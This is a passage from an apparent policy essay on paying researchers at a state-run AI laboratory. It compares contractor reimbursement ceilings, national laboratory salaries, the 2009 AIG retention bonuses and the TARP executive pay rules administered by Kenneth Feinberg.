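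Suppose an AI laboratory had 5,300 employees, as Anthropic does, and paid an average base salary of $300,000. Its base payroll would be $1.59 billion, its incentive pool about $48 million and its retention pool about $40 million. The two pools together would provide roughly $16,500 per employee, compared with about $810,000 a year in stock at Anthropic. If the laboratory spent the whole retention pool on its 300 most valuable researchers, each would receive about $132,500, which is a large bonus by most standards but small for people whose stock grants can run to millions.

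The limit on base salary would also be a problem for an AI laboratory. NNSA approves the director's salary every year and will not reimburse a higher salary for anyone else at the laboratory. That rule suits an organization where pay rises with rank, but AI companies compete for individual researchers, and the most valuable ones may not manage anybody. An AI laboratory under this rule would have to pay its director at least as much as its best researchers, or cover the difference itself.

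To keep senior managers in their posts, the contract penalizes their employer, Triad. If Triad removes or moves one of them within the first three years without approval, for reasons under its control, it forfeits three years of the government's reimbursement for that position's salary and bonuses. The penalty gives the managers themselves no financial reason to turn down a better offer.

### The reimbursement ceiling

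Congress has separately limited what the government may reimburse for any one contractor employee. A 2013 law, part of which is now in 41 U.S.C. 4304, set the limit at $487,000 a year and linked it to a federal index of employment costs. The White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) puts the limit for those contracts at $671,000 in 2025. In *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, the consultants Shire and Buchanan (2026) calculate a 2026 limit of $695,000 by increasing the 2025 figure in line with the index, which rose about 3.5%.

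The employer may pay more than the ceiling, which limits only what the government reimburses. If a contractor pays a researcher $1 million, it can seek reimbursement for up to $695,000 and must cover the other $305,000 from other funds. Shire and Buchanan explain that the ceiling covers bonuses and deferred compensation as well as salary, so calling the extra money a retention payment would not make it reimbursable. The government can also refuse to reimburse pay below the ceiling if that pay is unreasonable for the job.

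Imitating equity would not work well either. Federal cost rules generally bar the government from reimbursing contractors for pay whose value depends on changes in a share price. This includes "phantom stock", which pays employees cash as if they owned shares. A contractor could still offer such a scheme, but would have to fund it with its own money.

The law lets an agency head create "narrowly targeted" exceptions to the ceiling for scientists, engineers and other specialists if the agency needs those exceptions to keep its access to important skills. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* notice that put the ceiling into effect includes this power. An agency could make a good argument that frontier AI researchers qualify, but an exception for several thousand employees would be harder to describe as narrowly targeted.

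There is little sign that agencies have used exceptions of this kind. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had not created an exception for scientists and engineers under the earlier rules, and that this had minimal effect because the ceiling was then so high. Nextgov's *Lower contractor compensation caps now law* (January 2014) reported that the Pentagon had apparently never used its power to exceed the limit. The Department of the Navy's *Annex 23* contains a form on which naval offices report each year any waivers they have granted under the 2013 law, but it is unclear whether any agency has granted one.

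This history is a poor guide for an AI developer. Few contractor scientists earned enough in 2013 for the ceiling to matter, so the Pentagon had no strong reason to raise it for them. At Anthropic, the average employee already costs well over $695,000. An agency running a laboratory with staff that expensive would have to decide almost immediately whether to grant exceptions. Even if it did, the separate limit based on the director's salary would remain until the agency changed the contract.

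### What the laboratories pay and why people leave

The most recent official salary figure is for the director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the University of California runs for the Energy Department. In May 2026 the university's governance committee recommended a base salary of $825,000 for the incoming director, the computer scientist Katherine Yelick, according to the University of California Regents' *Approval of Appointment of and Compensation for Katherine Yelick as Laboratory Director* (2026). That is more than twice the highest salary OPM has ever approved under critical position pay. It is slightly less than the top of the salary range Anthropic has advertised for staff software engineers, who also receive stock. If the 2026 reimbursement ceiling applies to Yelick's post, the government can cover at most $695,000, and at least $130,000 a year must come from another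 source.

Contractors can add their own money to the pay that the government reimburses, at least for a laboratory's director. LLNL The True Story (2014), a blog about the weapons laboratories, reposted a newspaper report that the compensation of Los Alamos director Charles McMillan had passed $1.5 million, up from about $1.1 million in 2012. The laboratory said that a significant part of the money came from the private corporation that then managed Los Alamos, and that the total included growth in the value of McMillan's pension, so not all of it was cash. Sandia declined to give comparable figures for its officials, saying that their pay was proprietary.

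Directors' pay gives a generous upper estimate of what scientists and computing staff earn, especially at Los Alamos, where the director's salary caps everyone else's. A memo by the Federation of American Scientists draws on interviews with current and former staff at seven Energy Department laboratories, along with operators and recruiters. Many said that the laboratories paid better than the government and offered more security and a better work-life balance than industry. They also said that the laboratories struggled to match industry salaries and that personnel departments lacked money for targeted recruitment in fields such as AI.

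According to the FAS memo, many interviewees thought that interesting research, stable jobs and the freedom to pursue their own interests could make up for some of the difference in pay. Pensions used to help too, but changes to the operators' contracts have weakened them, which removed one reason to stay for a whole career. The memo does not measure how many people leave, and it covers scientists of all kinds, most of whom could not earn a million dollars a year elsewhere. The interviews suggest that people will accept less than industry pay to work at a laboratory, but they are little help in estimating how large a pay cut AI researchers would accept.

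When GAO asked defense contractors about lowering the ceiling on reimbursable compensation, they said it could hurt their ability to attract and keep top talent and might lead them to move people from government to commercial work. They had an interest in higher reimbursement, and they were predicting these effects rather than reporting them. But an AI company with both commercial and government work could plausibly respond the same way, since it would have good reason to put its best researchers wherever it could recover their full cost.

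### How far the money would go

The government could reimburse a contractor for up to $695,000 per employee, or 54% of Anthropic's average of $1.28 million, leaving a gap of $585,000 a year. The actual gap would be slightly smaller because Anthropic's figure includes some benefits and other costs that don't count toward the ceiling. Employment through a contractor is still much better for the employee than critical position pay, and it would be open to the whole staff. However, salaries near the ceiling would need approval and a much higher benchmark than most laboratories use.

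A contractor would have to use its fee or other private money to close the gap. If Triad spent the entire $47.2 million it earned in the first option year, it could raise the pay of about 80 employees from $695,000 to $1.28 million, and its partners would receive nothing for running the laboratory. The laboratory has around 15,000 workers, according to the Council on Competitiveness' *Dr. Thom Mason*, so the fee comes to about $3,100 for each.

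An AI developer's fee could be much larger, because its computers cost so much. Triad earned a little under 2.2% of the expected cost of its NNSA work. At the same rate, a laboratory that spent $20 billion a year, mostly on computing, would generate about $432 million in fees. That would close the average gap for roughly 740 people, which might include most of the researchers a state particularly wanted to keep, although the gap would be wider for the most senior of them. The government would probably resist paying the same percentage on a budget that was mostly for chips and electricity.

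Energy Department rules leave some room for supplements like these. When someone's pay exceeds the threshold, the contracting officer must approve it only if the government reimburses at least half of the total. At the 2026 ceiling, pay above $1.39 million would not require this approval, because the contractor would be covering more than half. To use this exemption, the contractor would need a lot of its own money every year.

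Researchers borrowed from another company could still receive equity. The Los Alamos contract allows Triad's parent organizations to lend it staff, and Triad reimburses them at cost. If an AI company were a parent of the new operator, its researchers could work at the state's laboratory while continuing to earn shares in their own company. The government would reimburse the expenses the rules allowed, and the company would pay the rest. But those researchers would have a direct financial stake in one of the laboratory's competitors, and their employer would have some say over whether they stayed.

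None of this gives the laboratory's own staff a share in its success. The government could make up for that by setting a larger fee and expecting the contractor to pass it on to staff. But it would then be paying indirectly what Congress has told agencies not to reimburse directly, and an auditor would soon notice.

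## The case for paying the market price, and the AIG bonuses of 2009

A government could also leave the developer as a company and pay its researchers whatever it takes to keep them. Their pay would look extravagant next to a civil servant's, but losing them might cost more. Hardly anyone has made this argument about a nationalized AI laboratory. Managers of the insurer American International Group (AIG) used it to defend the company's bonuses to Congress in 2009, when the US government owned most of AIG. The House responded by voting to tax the bonuses at 90%.

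### Why a researcher might be worth millions

Some researchers know things that nobody has written down, such as which expensive experiments failed and why. If they leave, the developer may have to pay to relearn those things, while a rival that hires them gets the knowledge for the cost of a salary. Supporters of market pay can add that an employer who breaks pay contracts will struggle to get anyone to trust its next promise.

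Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, helps explain why the sums are so large. Its rough estimates put the pay of the most sought-after researchers above $30 million a year, more than ten times what most of their colleagues earn. They don't have to be ten times better to earn that much. The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and hiring more people doesn't make up for hiring a better one.

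Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. An improvement to a model reaches all of its users at once. Laboratories also have a limited number of chips, so extra researchers would mostly be waiting for the same computers. Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Adding another very good researcher doesn't help much, because that person tends to find the same two.

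Suppose each of those experiments costs $100 million. The very good researcher would need fifteen experiments to learn as much as the superstar learns from ten, which would cost an extra $500 million. Even a researcher who got just 1% more out of the $1 billion spent on ten experiments would be worth about $10 million. The numbers are invented, but they show why pay has risen along with computing budgets.

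Epoch AI does not treat high pay as proof of high value, because nobody has a good way to measure researcher quality and laboratories may overestimate its importance. Companies racing each other may also bid pay up past the point where society benefits. A government that pays the market price may therefore pay more than a researcher is worth to the public. A state that stopped selling its models would gain less from a slightly better one, but would still have to match rivals' offers.

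The superstar argument also applies to fewer people than a takeover would affect. It is a good argument for paying a few dozen researchers very well, and perhaps a few hundred, but it is much weaker for the rest of the staff, since two competent engineers can often do more than one excellent one.

### AIG's Financial Products unit and its retention plan

AIG sold insurance in more than 130 countries and had over 100,000 employees. About 400 of them worked in its Financial Products unit, which traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bond's price). The unit had sold credit default swaps, in which the seller collects regular payments and promises to compensate the buyer if a bond or loan goes bad. Many of its swaps covered mortgage-backed securities. When those securities fell in value, AIG owed the buyers collateral that it didn't have.

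The fullest official account is SIGTARP's *Extent of Federal Agencies' Oversight of AIG Compensation Varied* (2009). SIGTARP was the inspector general for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the 2008 fund the government used to rescue banks, AIG and carmakers. SIGTARP attributed about $19 billion of AIG's nearly $25 billion loss in the third quarter of 2008 to swaps of this kind.

On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government received a 79.9% stake in the company. The Treasury invested another $40 billion of TARP money in November. Edward Liddy, the retired head of the insurer Allstate, ran AIG at the government's request for $1 a year.

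AIG drew up the unit's retention plan in December 2007, nine months before the rescue, and staff signed up in early 2008. The plan guaranteed them fixed payments if they worked until certain dates. According to AIG's own description, reprinted in emptywheel's *AIG* (2009), staff could also qualify if they resigned for good reason or lost their jobs through no fault of their own.

AIG adopted the plan because its usual incentives had stopped working. Much of the staff's pay depended on the unit's profits, and by March 2009 they had lost around $790 million in deferred pay. The plan promised them cash instead. A state that took over an AI developer could face the same problem if the takeover caused the shares to fall. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, objected that the contracts locked in most bonuses at 2007 levels despite obvious signs that 2008 would be disastrous (Insurance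 Journal, 2009).

The plan covered the whole unit, including a kitchen assistant who received $7,700. In March 2009 the average payment was just over $400,000, or 2.5 times the unit's average salary. Politicians and newspapers quoted several different totals, partly because they were counting different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $165 million | The unit's March 2009 payments, as AIG and the Treasury gave them at the time |
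| $168 million | The same payments in SIGTARP's audit |
| $237 million | The unit's payments for the first year: $69 million in December 2008 and $168 million in March 2009 |
| $475 million | Both years of the unit's plan |
| Just over $1 billion | All 13 retention plans across AIG, for almost 5,200 people |
| More than $1.75 billion | Those plans plus ordinary bonuses and deferred pay across AIG |

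### Who knew about the payments

AIG briefed an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on the plan in late September 2008 and told another official the total on October 1. A larger group at the bank learned the amounts on November 11. According to SIGTARP, these officials worried more about other threats to AIG's ability to repay its loans, and they thought the company needed the traders to close out the deals. The Treasury negotiated pay limits for 57 senior AIG executives in November, but none of them were due payments under the unit's plan.

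Some information was also public. According to a ProPublica timeline, AIG told the Securities and Exchange Commission about a retention program on September 22, 2008. That program covered about 130 executives and had different payment dates, so it was probably another of AIG's plans. Representative Elijah Cummings wrote to Liddy on December 1 asking for full details. He later complained, in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *AIG Bonuses* (2009), that Liddy had told him about 168 recipients when the company-wide number was about 4,500. In late January, Representative Paul Kanjorski called Liddy to warn of a public outcry.

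On February 28, 2009, New York Fed officials emailed the amounts and dates of the AIG bonuses to the Treasury's lawyers and warned, "it will not be easy for Treasury and the Fed to defend." A Treasury official told SIGTARP that the email raised no concerns. SIGTARP found no sign that the Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, knew the details until March 10, although he had run the New York Fed until that January. AIG made the payments on March 13.

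SIGTARP thought the Treasury might have missed a chance to renegotiate. In early March the Treasury was arranging up to $30 billion in further aid to AIG, and it could have made new pay terms a condition of that aid.

### Liddy's defense

On March 18, Liddy told a House subcommittee that the payments were distasteful and that he would never have approved the original contracts (House Committee on Financial Services, *American International Group's Impact on the Global Economy*, 2009). But he said of the $165 million, "We thought that was a good trade." The unit still held derivatives with a notional value of $1.6 trillion, down from $2.7 trillion at the start of 2008. Traders had to hedge them every day by making offsetting trades, so that market movements didn't cause large losses. Liddy feared that the traders would leave if AIG refused to pay, and that one failed contract could set off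 defaults on others and bankrupt the company.

Comparing the payments with the $1.6 trillion makes them look too small, because that figure is a notional value. Notional value is the sum a contract uses to calculate what each side pays, and most of it never changes hands. Liddy also made a more reasonable comparison, with the roughly $80 billion that taxpayers had already invested in AIG. The payments came to about 0.2% of that, so they were worth making if they reduced the chance of losing the whole investment by more than 0.2 percentage points.

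One problem with this argument is that almost any payment would pass that test. If the payments reduced the risk by two percentage points, it would have justified spending $1.6 billion. The argument also compares paying everyone in full with paying nothing, when AIG could have tried offering less or paying only the people who managed the riskiest contracts. According to ABC News' *AIG Bonuses 'Staggering' in Size, Seven Execs Received Over $4 Million Each* (2009), the top ten recipients alone got $42 million.

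Representative Michael Capuano asked Liddy whether these were really the only people who could do the job, when much of Wall Street was out of work. Liddy said they weren't, but that every contract was different and a newcomer would need to learn them. AIG had already brought in extra people to study the unit's 22 or 24 portfolios as a backup. So the traders' knowledge could be passed on, but it would take time. Representative Brad Sherman pointed out that AIG's regulators employed experts in credit default swaps for $100,000 to $150,000 a year. Their general expertise would have been some help, but they didn't know AIG's contracts.

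The most embarrassing fact was Cuomo's report that 73 people had received at least $1 million each and that 11 of them, including one who got $4.6 million, had already left. Liddy explained that AIG had asked these people to close down their own portfolios. Once they finished, their jobs no longer existed and they had earned the money. That is a sensible way to pay for a closure, because someone who gets paid only for staying has a reason to work slowly, but it was still very hard to defend "retention payments" to people who had left.

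### Whether AIG had to pay

AIG's outside lawyers concluded that the contracts were binding. A firm advising the Treasury and the New York Fed said the same informally, and on March 27 the Justice Department found little legal merit in the alternatives to paying. The Los Angeles Times' *Ailing AIG stands by need for bonuses* reported that the February 2009 stimulus law tightened pay limits at rescued companies but exempted bonuses under written contracts signed by February 11.

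Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in *American International Group* that he first asked that AIG not pay the bonuses and then asked for a lawsuit. Legal staff advised against suing because Connecticut law provided for heavy punitive damages, so employees might receive two or three times as much if the suit failed.

Kanjorski thought AIG should have told its employees to sue. A case would have taken two or three years, and by then the company might have recovered or gone bankrupt. Barney Frank, who chaired the full committee, wanted the government to sue over poor performance as AIG's owner, rather than interfere as a regulator in someone else's contract. Cuomo noticed that AIG had persuaded the unit's staff to accept new salaries for 2009 in exchange for their retention payments, which suggested it could have negotiated over the payments too.

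Liddy's own testimony weakened the legal defense. He told the subcommittee that AIG was paying nothing to Joseph Cassano, the unit's former head, or to a few others who had built its strategy, "despite what the contracts say". He also agreed that the contracts would probably have been void if AIG had gone bankrupt. This was the strongest argument against paying the staff, since most of them would have received nothing without the rescue.

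But AIG was right to worry about trust. If it had refused to make the first payment, it would have been asking the traders to spend another year or more eliminating their own jobs in return for a promised second payment in March 2010. Liddy admitted that the fear of resignations mattered more to him than the legal advice.

### The White House and Congress respond

Geithner (2009) wrote in *Treasury Department Releases Text of Letter From Secretary Geithner to Hill Leadership* that President Obama shared the public's outrage. Obama told Geithner to look for any way to get the money back. Geithner promised to make AIG repay it and to deduct the same sum from the company's next $30 billion of aid. An agreement in April gave AIG five years to repay $165 million. But the government owned about 80% of AIG, so most of the repayment came out of its own investment. By that measure, taxpayers gained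 only about $33 million.

On March 19 the House voted 328 to 93 for a 90% tax on bonuses. It applied to employees with family incomes above $250,000 at companies that had received at least $5 billion in aid, so it would have covered employees well beyond AIG. An employee with a $400,000 bonus would have kept $40,000. Charles Rangel, who introduced the bill, said that state and local governments would take the other 10%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Lawmakers OK Bonus Bill (With Text)* (2009). All but six of the Democrats who voted supported the bill, while Republicans voted 85 for and 87 against, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 143*.

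The Senate's version was a 70% tax covering companies that had received as little as $100 million. Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican, blocked the first attempt to pass it and said it needed more study (Insurance Journal's *U.S. House Passes Measure to Recoup AIG Bonuses* (2009)). Within days some recipients had agreed to return their bonuses. The Senate "retreated", according to a New York Times report reprinted in Spear's' *NYT* (2009).

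The House bill eventually became law, but without the tax. LegiScan's *US HB1586* shows that Congress replaced the bill's text but kept its number, H.R. 1586, and that Obama signed the resulting law, which included $10 billion for education jobs, in August 2010.

### The threats and the resignation letter

At the hearing, Frank asked for the names of recipients who hadn't returned their payments and said he would seek a subpoena if Liddy refused. Liddy wanted a promise of confidentiality first, and read out threats AIG had received, including one that executives and their families should be "executed with piano wire around their necks".

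Liddy had asked everyone who received more than $100,000 to return at least half. He predicted that many would send their resignations with the money. On March 23 Cuomo announced that 15 of the top 20 recipients had agreed to return everything, and AIG said that a "handful" of senior executives in the unit had resigned (Insurance Journal's *15 AIG Employees Give Back Bonuses* (2009)).

Two days later the New York Times published a resignation letter to Liddy from DeSantis, an executive vice president in the unit. In *AIG Financial Products Employee's Public Resignation Letter*, DeSantis (2009) described working at the company for eleven years, mostly in its profitable stock and commodity businesses, and having no involvement in the credit default swaps. After the crash DeSantis stayed on for $1 a year to help dismantle the unit, while AIG repeatedly promised to honor the retention contracts.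 Colleagues turned down offers from more stable employers because of those promises.

DeSantis had received $742,006.40 after tax and planned to donate all of it to people hurt by the recession. His main complaint in the letter was that Liddy had betrayed the staff by failing to defend them in front of Congress, and by asking for the money back after approving the payments, some of them three months early. An AIG spokesperson told PropertyCasualty360 (2009) that Liddy could approve early payment and still dislike it.

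CJR's *Journal Inside the AIG Wagon-Circling* (2009) called the letter self-righteous and pointed out that taxpayers had paid the bonus. That doesn't help an employer that still needs the work done. AIG had paid DeSantis in full and he still resigned, which suggests that a retention payment can fail if the employer won't defend it in public. The letter is only one person's account, though, and someone with enough savings to give away $742,000 could afford to resign.

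### The repayments and the end of the unit

By the end of August 2009, employees had promised to return about $45 million and had returned a little over $19 million, SIGTARP reported. The returned money was about 11% of what they had received in March. Some of those who had promised to return money had left the company, and others were waiting to see whether AIG would make the second payment, worth about $198 million, in March 2010.

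Kenneth Feinberg, the Treasury's new Special Master for pay at the companies that had received the most help, told AIG to reduce that sum. He couldn't formally require the cut, because the contracts were older than the pay rules. SIGTARP warned that it might lead to more resignations and fewer repayments, and recommended that Feinberg consult the New York Fed, which had been studying AIG's pay for a year.

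In February 2010 AIG settled with most of the unit's staff, who accepted cuts of roughly 10% to 20% in exchange for being paid a few weeks early. AIG paid out about $100 million and counted the cuts toward the $45 million that employees had promised to return. A year earlier Liddy had thought such a compromise impossible. It ended up costing both sides fairly little, although by then the staff had seen what could happen if they insisted on full payment.

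The collapse that Liddy feared did not happen. The notional value of the unit's derivatives fell from $1.6 trillion in March 2009 to $1.3 trillion in June, about $940 billion at the end of 2009 and about $350 billion at the end of 2010. AIG finished actively winding down the portfolio in mid-2011. The Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, and the government reported an overall gain of about $23 billion on the rescue.

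Supporters of market pay can say that AIG mostly paid what it had promised and that the wind-down succeeded. Skeptics can reply that the unit kept shrinking through the worst of the uproar, even as AIG reported hundreds of resignations across the unit and its other businesses. Neither side can show what would have happened if AIG had refused to pay. The recovery in financial markets that began in spring 2009 also made the remaining contracts easier to sell or cancel, regardless of who was managing them.

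### How well the comparison fits an AI developer

AI researchers would have a better claim to their money than AIG's traders did. The public blamed the traders' unit for the losses that made the rescue necessary, even though most of the people who had sold the swaps were gone. The most persuasive argument against AIG's staff was that they would have had nothing without taxpayers' help. The government couldn't say that to researchers at a successful AI developer, which it would be taking over by choice.

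The threat to leave would also be more serious. Financial companies were cutting jobs in March 2009, while AI developers in 2026 are competing fiercely for researchers. A trader who left AIG mostly made AIG's own work harder, but a researcher who left a state-run developer could also help a rival by bringing it the results of experiments that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

But retaining staff at an AI developer would cost much more, and the expense would continue. AIG was closing its unit, so it could tie payments to portfolios that would eventually be empty, and the plan lasted two years. A developer the state wanted to keep running would need to retain people indefinitely. The $4.3 billion a year needed to replace Anthropic's stock awards is roughly 26 times the payments that led to the House vote. A few superstars would each earn $30 million, while the largest payment in the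 AIG unit was about $6.4 million.

A government could reduce the cost by paying market rates only to people it would struggle to replace. AIG's plan covered everybody, although the small payments to support staff made up very little of the total. Choosing the right researchers would be harder than choosing traders, because nobody has a measure of research talent as good as the size of a trader's portfolio. Managers would be tempted to include too many people.

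A government that planned to pay the market price would have to decide before the takeover, while it could still negotiate, which contracts to honor. SIGTARP recommended that whenever the Treasury considered taking a large stake in a financial institution, it first review the institution's obligations, including any that might damage its credibility. At Anthropic, that review would have to start with the unvested shares.

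## The case for limiting pay in the public interest

A government could decide what staff at a public institution ought to earn instead of matching private offers, and accept that some of them will leave. Officials and legislators argued for pay limits in 2009, when banks, carmakers and AIG were relying on public money. Their arguments concerned executives of rescued companies, so not all of them apply to AI researchers. But the rules they wrote show in detail how a government can set pay at companies it partly owns, and where doing so is difficult.

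### Why limit pay at all

On February 4, 2009, President Obama announced a $500,000 salary limit for top executives at the companies that had received the most government help. SIGTARP's *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation of Companies Receiving Exceptional Assistance Under TARP* (2012) quotes Obama's objection to executives "being rewarded for failure" at taxpayers' expense. A week earlier, New York's comptroller had announced that Wall Street firms paid $18.4 billion in bonuses for 2008.

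Much of the case for limits rests on the risk that taxpayers carry. Staff of a rescued company keep their bonuses if it recovers, but taxpayers lose their investment if it collapses. Representative Edolphus Towns, who chaired the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, said in October 2009 that Americans didn't resent people for making a lot of money but were angry that bosses at "virtual wards of the State" were taking "in effect, our millions". A state that bought an AI developer's chips and covered its losses would carry a similar risk, even if the company had never failed.

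Supporters of limits can also argue that the market rate is the wrong measure of what staff should earn. Geithner testified that executive pay had helped cause the financial crisis by encouraging excessive risk-taking. If that's right, bankers' pay in 2007 partly reflected what banks would spend to take risks whose losses the public later covered. AI developers may likewise pay most for researchers who can help them release a model before their rivals do. A government that took over a developer to slow that race would have little reason to match the salaries the race had produced.

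The last argument is that limiting pay helps keep public support. Obama presented the limits as a way "to restore trust", and Senator Christopher Dodd told the Senate that stricter rules would assure taxpayers that companies were using their money properly. The House vote to tax the AIG bonuses showed how quickly that support could disappear. If an AI laboratory depended on Congress for its computing budget, losing that budget would do more damage than losing some of its researchers.

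Darrell Issa, the senior Republican on Towns's committee, thought the bailouts were the real mistake. He pointed out that AIG had passed billions of dollars to Goldman Sachs and other firms, paying them in full for contracts that a bankruptcy court would probably have settled for less. Those sums were far larger than the bonuses. Pay limits can make an expensive policy look disciplined without making it much cheaper, and the same would be true of an AI developer that spent most of its money on computers.

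### The rules from October 2008 to February 2009

The law that created TARP, signed on October 3, 2008, put no ceiling on pay. It required companies to remove incentives for their top five executives to take excessive risks, and to recover bonuses based on false accounts. It also banned "golden parachutes", large payments to executives who leave. Under the Treasury's first rules, companies could pay an executive more than $500,000 but could not deduct the excess from their taxable income.

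The Treasury's guidance of February 4, 2009 went further, proposing to limit senior executives' pay at the most heavily supported companies to $500,000 a year, with anything more in restricted stock tied to conditions such as repaying the government (U.S. Treasury, *TARP Standards for Compensation and Corporate Governance*, 2009). Companies in the ordinary programs could waive the limit if they disclosed the pay and, if asked, held a nonbinding shareholder vote. The guidance did not cover investments the government had already made.

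Congress replaced most of this before the Treasury could put it fully into effect. Senators Ron Wyden and Olympia Snowe wanted companies to repay cash bonuses above $100,000. The final amendment, which became law on February 17 as part of the economic stimulus package, included neither that proposal nor the $500,000 limit. It banned bonuses, retention payments and other incentive pay for a company's highest earners. According to the U.S. Code's *Executive compensation and corporate governance*, the ban covered one person at a company that had received less than $25 million and at least 25 people at a company that had received $500 million or more.

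The amendment exempted long-term restricted stock if it made up no more than a third of the employee's total pay for the year and did not fully vest until the company had repaid the government. For example, someone with a $1 million salary could receive $500,000 in restricted stock, a third of the $1.5 million total. Raising the salary to $2 million would allow $1 million in stock. Since the law set no ceiling on salaries, companies had a reason to raise them.

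The ban did not stop AIG's payments in March because it exempted contracts signed by February 11. Congress also let companies repay the government at any time, after consulting their regulators, and repayment freed them from the pay rules.

### The Special Master and salary stock

In June 2009 the Treasury issued a rule to carry out the amendment and appointed Kenneth Feinberg as Special Master. He had authority over seven companies: AIG, Bank of America, Citigroup, General Motors, Chrysler, and the finance companies GMAC (later Ally) and Chrysler Financial. At each one he set individual pay for the 25 highest earners. For the next 75 he approved only the structure of their pay, and approval was automatic if they received no more than $500,000 apart from long-term restricted stock.

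The 25 could include employees who were not executives, and at an AI developer they would probably include many researchers who manage nobody. The list was based on pay in the previous year, and the Treasury recognized that a company might move staff on and off it in alternate years. An AI developer could do this quite easily by awarding several years' worth of stock at once.

Many bankers had received most of their pay as bonuses, so after the bonus ban the Treasury allowed companies to pay them in salary stock. These are shares paid as part of regular salary, which belong to the employee immediately but can be sold only later. In the rule's example, an employee who earns $5,000 a week receives $2,500 in cash and shares worth $2,500 on payday. The company could stop the employee from selling the shares for years, but it could not take them back if the employee resigned, because that would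 make them a banned retention payment.

This makes salary stock a fairly weak way to keep people. Feinberg testified that he used it to encourage executives to stay and benefit from the company's future profits. But unlike a researcher with unvested stock, an executive who resigned would keep the shares and benefit from whatever their former colleagues achieved.

The rule also made it harder to hire people on the list. New employees often ask for an award to replace the stock they give up at their old company, and the Treasury treated these awards as retention payments too. An AI developer under the same rule would struggle to recruit a senior researcher who had several million dollars in unvested shares elsewhere.

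### How Feinberg set pay

Feinberg had to reject pay that conflicted with the purposes of the law or was "otherwise contrary to the public interest". Feinberg (2010), in *Final Report of Special Master Kenneth R. Feinberg*, lists six factors for deciding this:

- whether the pay encouraged excessive risks
- whether it left the company competitive enough to repay taxpayers
- how the company divided it between salary, incentives and other benefits
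- how much of it depended on performance
- how it compared with pay for similar jobs at similar companies
- what the employee contributed to the company's value

Feinberg could decide how much weight each factor deserved. He told SIGTARP that the factors were inherently inconsistent, because the companies were supposed to stay competitive while giving up some kinds of pay their competitors offered.

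His office generally limited total pay to the median for similar employees elsewhere. It then set the cash salary, normally at no more than $500,000, with exceptions for "good cause". The rest came as stock, with up to a third of total pay in long-term restricted stock and the remainder in salary stock. If the median for a job was $3 million, the employee might receive $500,000 in cash, $1 million in restricted stock and $1.5 million in salary stock.

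About twelve people did this work, including five lawyers and four pay specialists, with advice from two professors. Once a company had submitted its proposals in full, the office had 60 days to decide.

The first main set of rulings, in October 2009, covered 137 people. U.S. Treasury's *The Special Master for TARP Executive Compensation Issues First Rulings* reports that average cash pay fell by more than 90% from 2008 levels and average total pay by more than 50%. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011), a body that monitored TARP for Congress, put the average cut in total pay at 54.8%, with a range from 24.2% to 85.6%. Cash pay fell more than total pay because Feinberg had turned much of the cash into stock. Executives could sell their salary stock in three yearly installments starting in 2011, or earlier if their company repaid the government.

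Some cash salaries rose. Some Citigroup employees had earned salaries of about $200,000 plus large cash bonuses, and Feinberg's staff thought they would leave if the lost bonuses were replaced entirely with stock they couldn't sell for years. At General Motors, officials noticed that Feinberg's office was setting salaries just under the limit, at amounts such as $495,000, $490,000 and $485,000.

One of the hardest cases was the head of Phibro, Citigroup's commodities trading unit, who was due a large cash bonus. Feinberg rejected the bonus, and Citigroup then agreed to sell Phibro to a company that had received no bailout money. The rules had kept taxpayers from funding the bonus, but Citigroup was giving up the whole business. A state could refuse to sell part of an AI laboratory, but it couldn't stop a team of researchers from resigning together to start a company.

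### The AIG chief executive's package

Feinberg's largest approval went to Robert Benmosche, who succeeded Liddy as AIG's chief executive in August 2009. The letter approving the new package, U.S. Treasury's *Proposed Compensation Payments and Structure for Robert H. Benmosche* (2009), sets out these terms:

| Part of the package | Yearly amount | When Benmosche could use it | If he resigned after one year |
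|---|---|---|---|
| Cash salary | $3 million | Immediately | He kept it |
| Salary stock | $4 million | From August 2014 | He kept it but still had to wait to sell |
| Long-term stock award | Up to $3.5 million | After two years' service, if he met performance goals and AIG met the TARP repayment conditions | He lost it |
| Total | Up to $10.5 million | | |

The long-term award was exactly a third of the total, the most the law allowed. The cash salary was six times Feinberg's usual limit.

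Because much of the package was in stock, its value depended on how AIG did. Suppose Benmosche earned the full award for one year and AIG's share price had halved by the time he could sell. Before tax, the package would be worth $6.75 million: $3 million in cash, $2 million in salary stock and $1.75 million from the award. If the price had doubled, it would be worth $18 million. If he missed every performance goal and the price stayed the same, he would still receive $7 million.

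Feinberg judged the total appropriate compared with the pay of chief executives at similar companies. He counted the salary stock as performance pay because its value depended on AIG's share price over five years. AIG could also recover incentive pay that had been based on materially inaccurate accounts, and Benmosche would get no severance.

To receive the salary stock, Benmosche also had to agree not to work for competing insurers or recruit AIG's senior staff. These terms may have discouraged him from leaving more than the stock did. They would be hard to copy at an AI developer in San Francisco, because California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Congress could override that rule in a takeover law, but researchers might resent the restriction more than a pay cut.

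### The inspector general's criticism

SIGTARP concluded in 2012 that Feinberg could not effectively control excessive pay, because his most important goal was to get the companies to repay taxpayers. The companies warned him that executives would leave. Treasury officials reminded him how much money AIG owed and told him that paying its staff in stock rather than cash could endanger the company. Feinberg told SIGTARP that AIG alone caused 80% of his headaches in 2009.

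One reversal shows how much a threat to leave could achieve. In December 2009 Feinberg reconsidered the pay of an AIG executive who had planned to leave at the end of the year but decided to stay. According to Insurance Day's *AIG bonus backdown*, the executive would receive a $450,000 salary, about $1 million in restricted stock and about $3.3 million in other stock. The cash was still under the limit, but the executive was not sacrificing much with a total of about $4.75 million.

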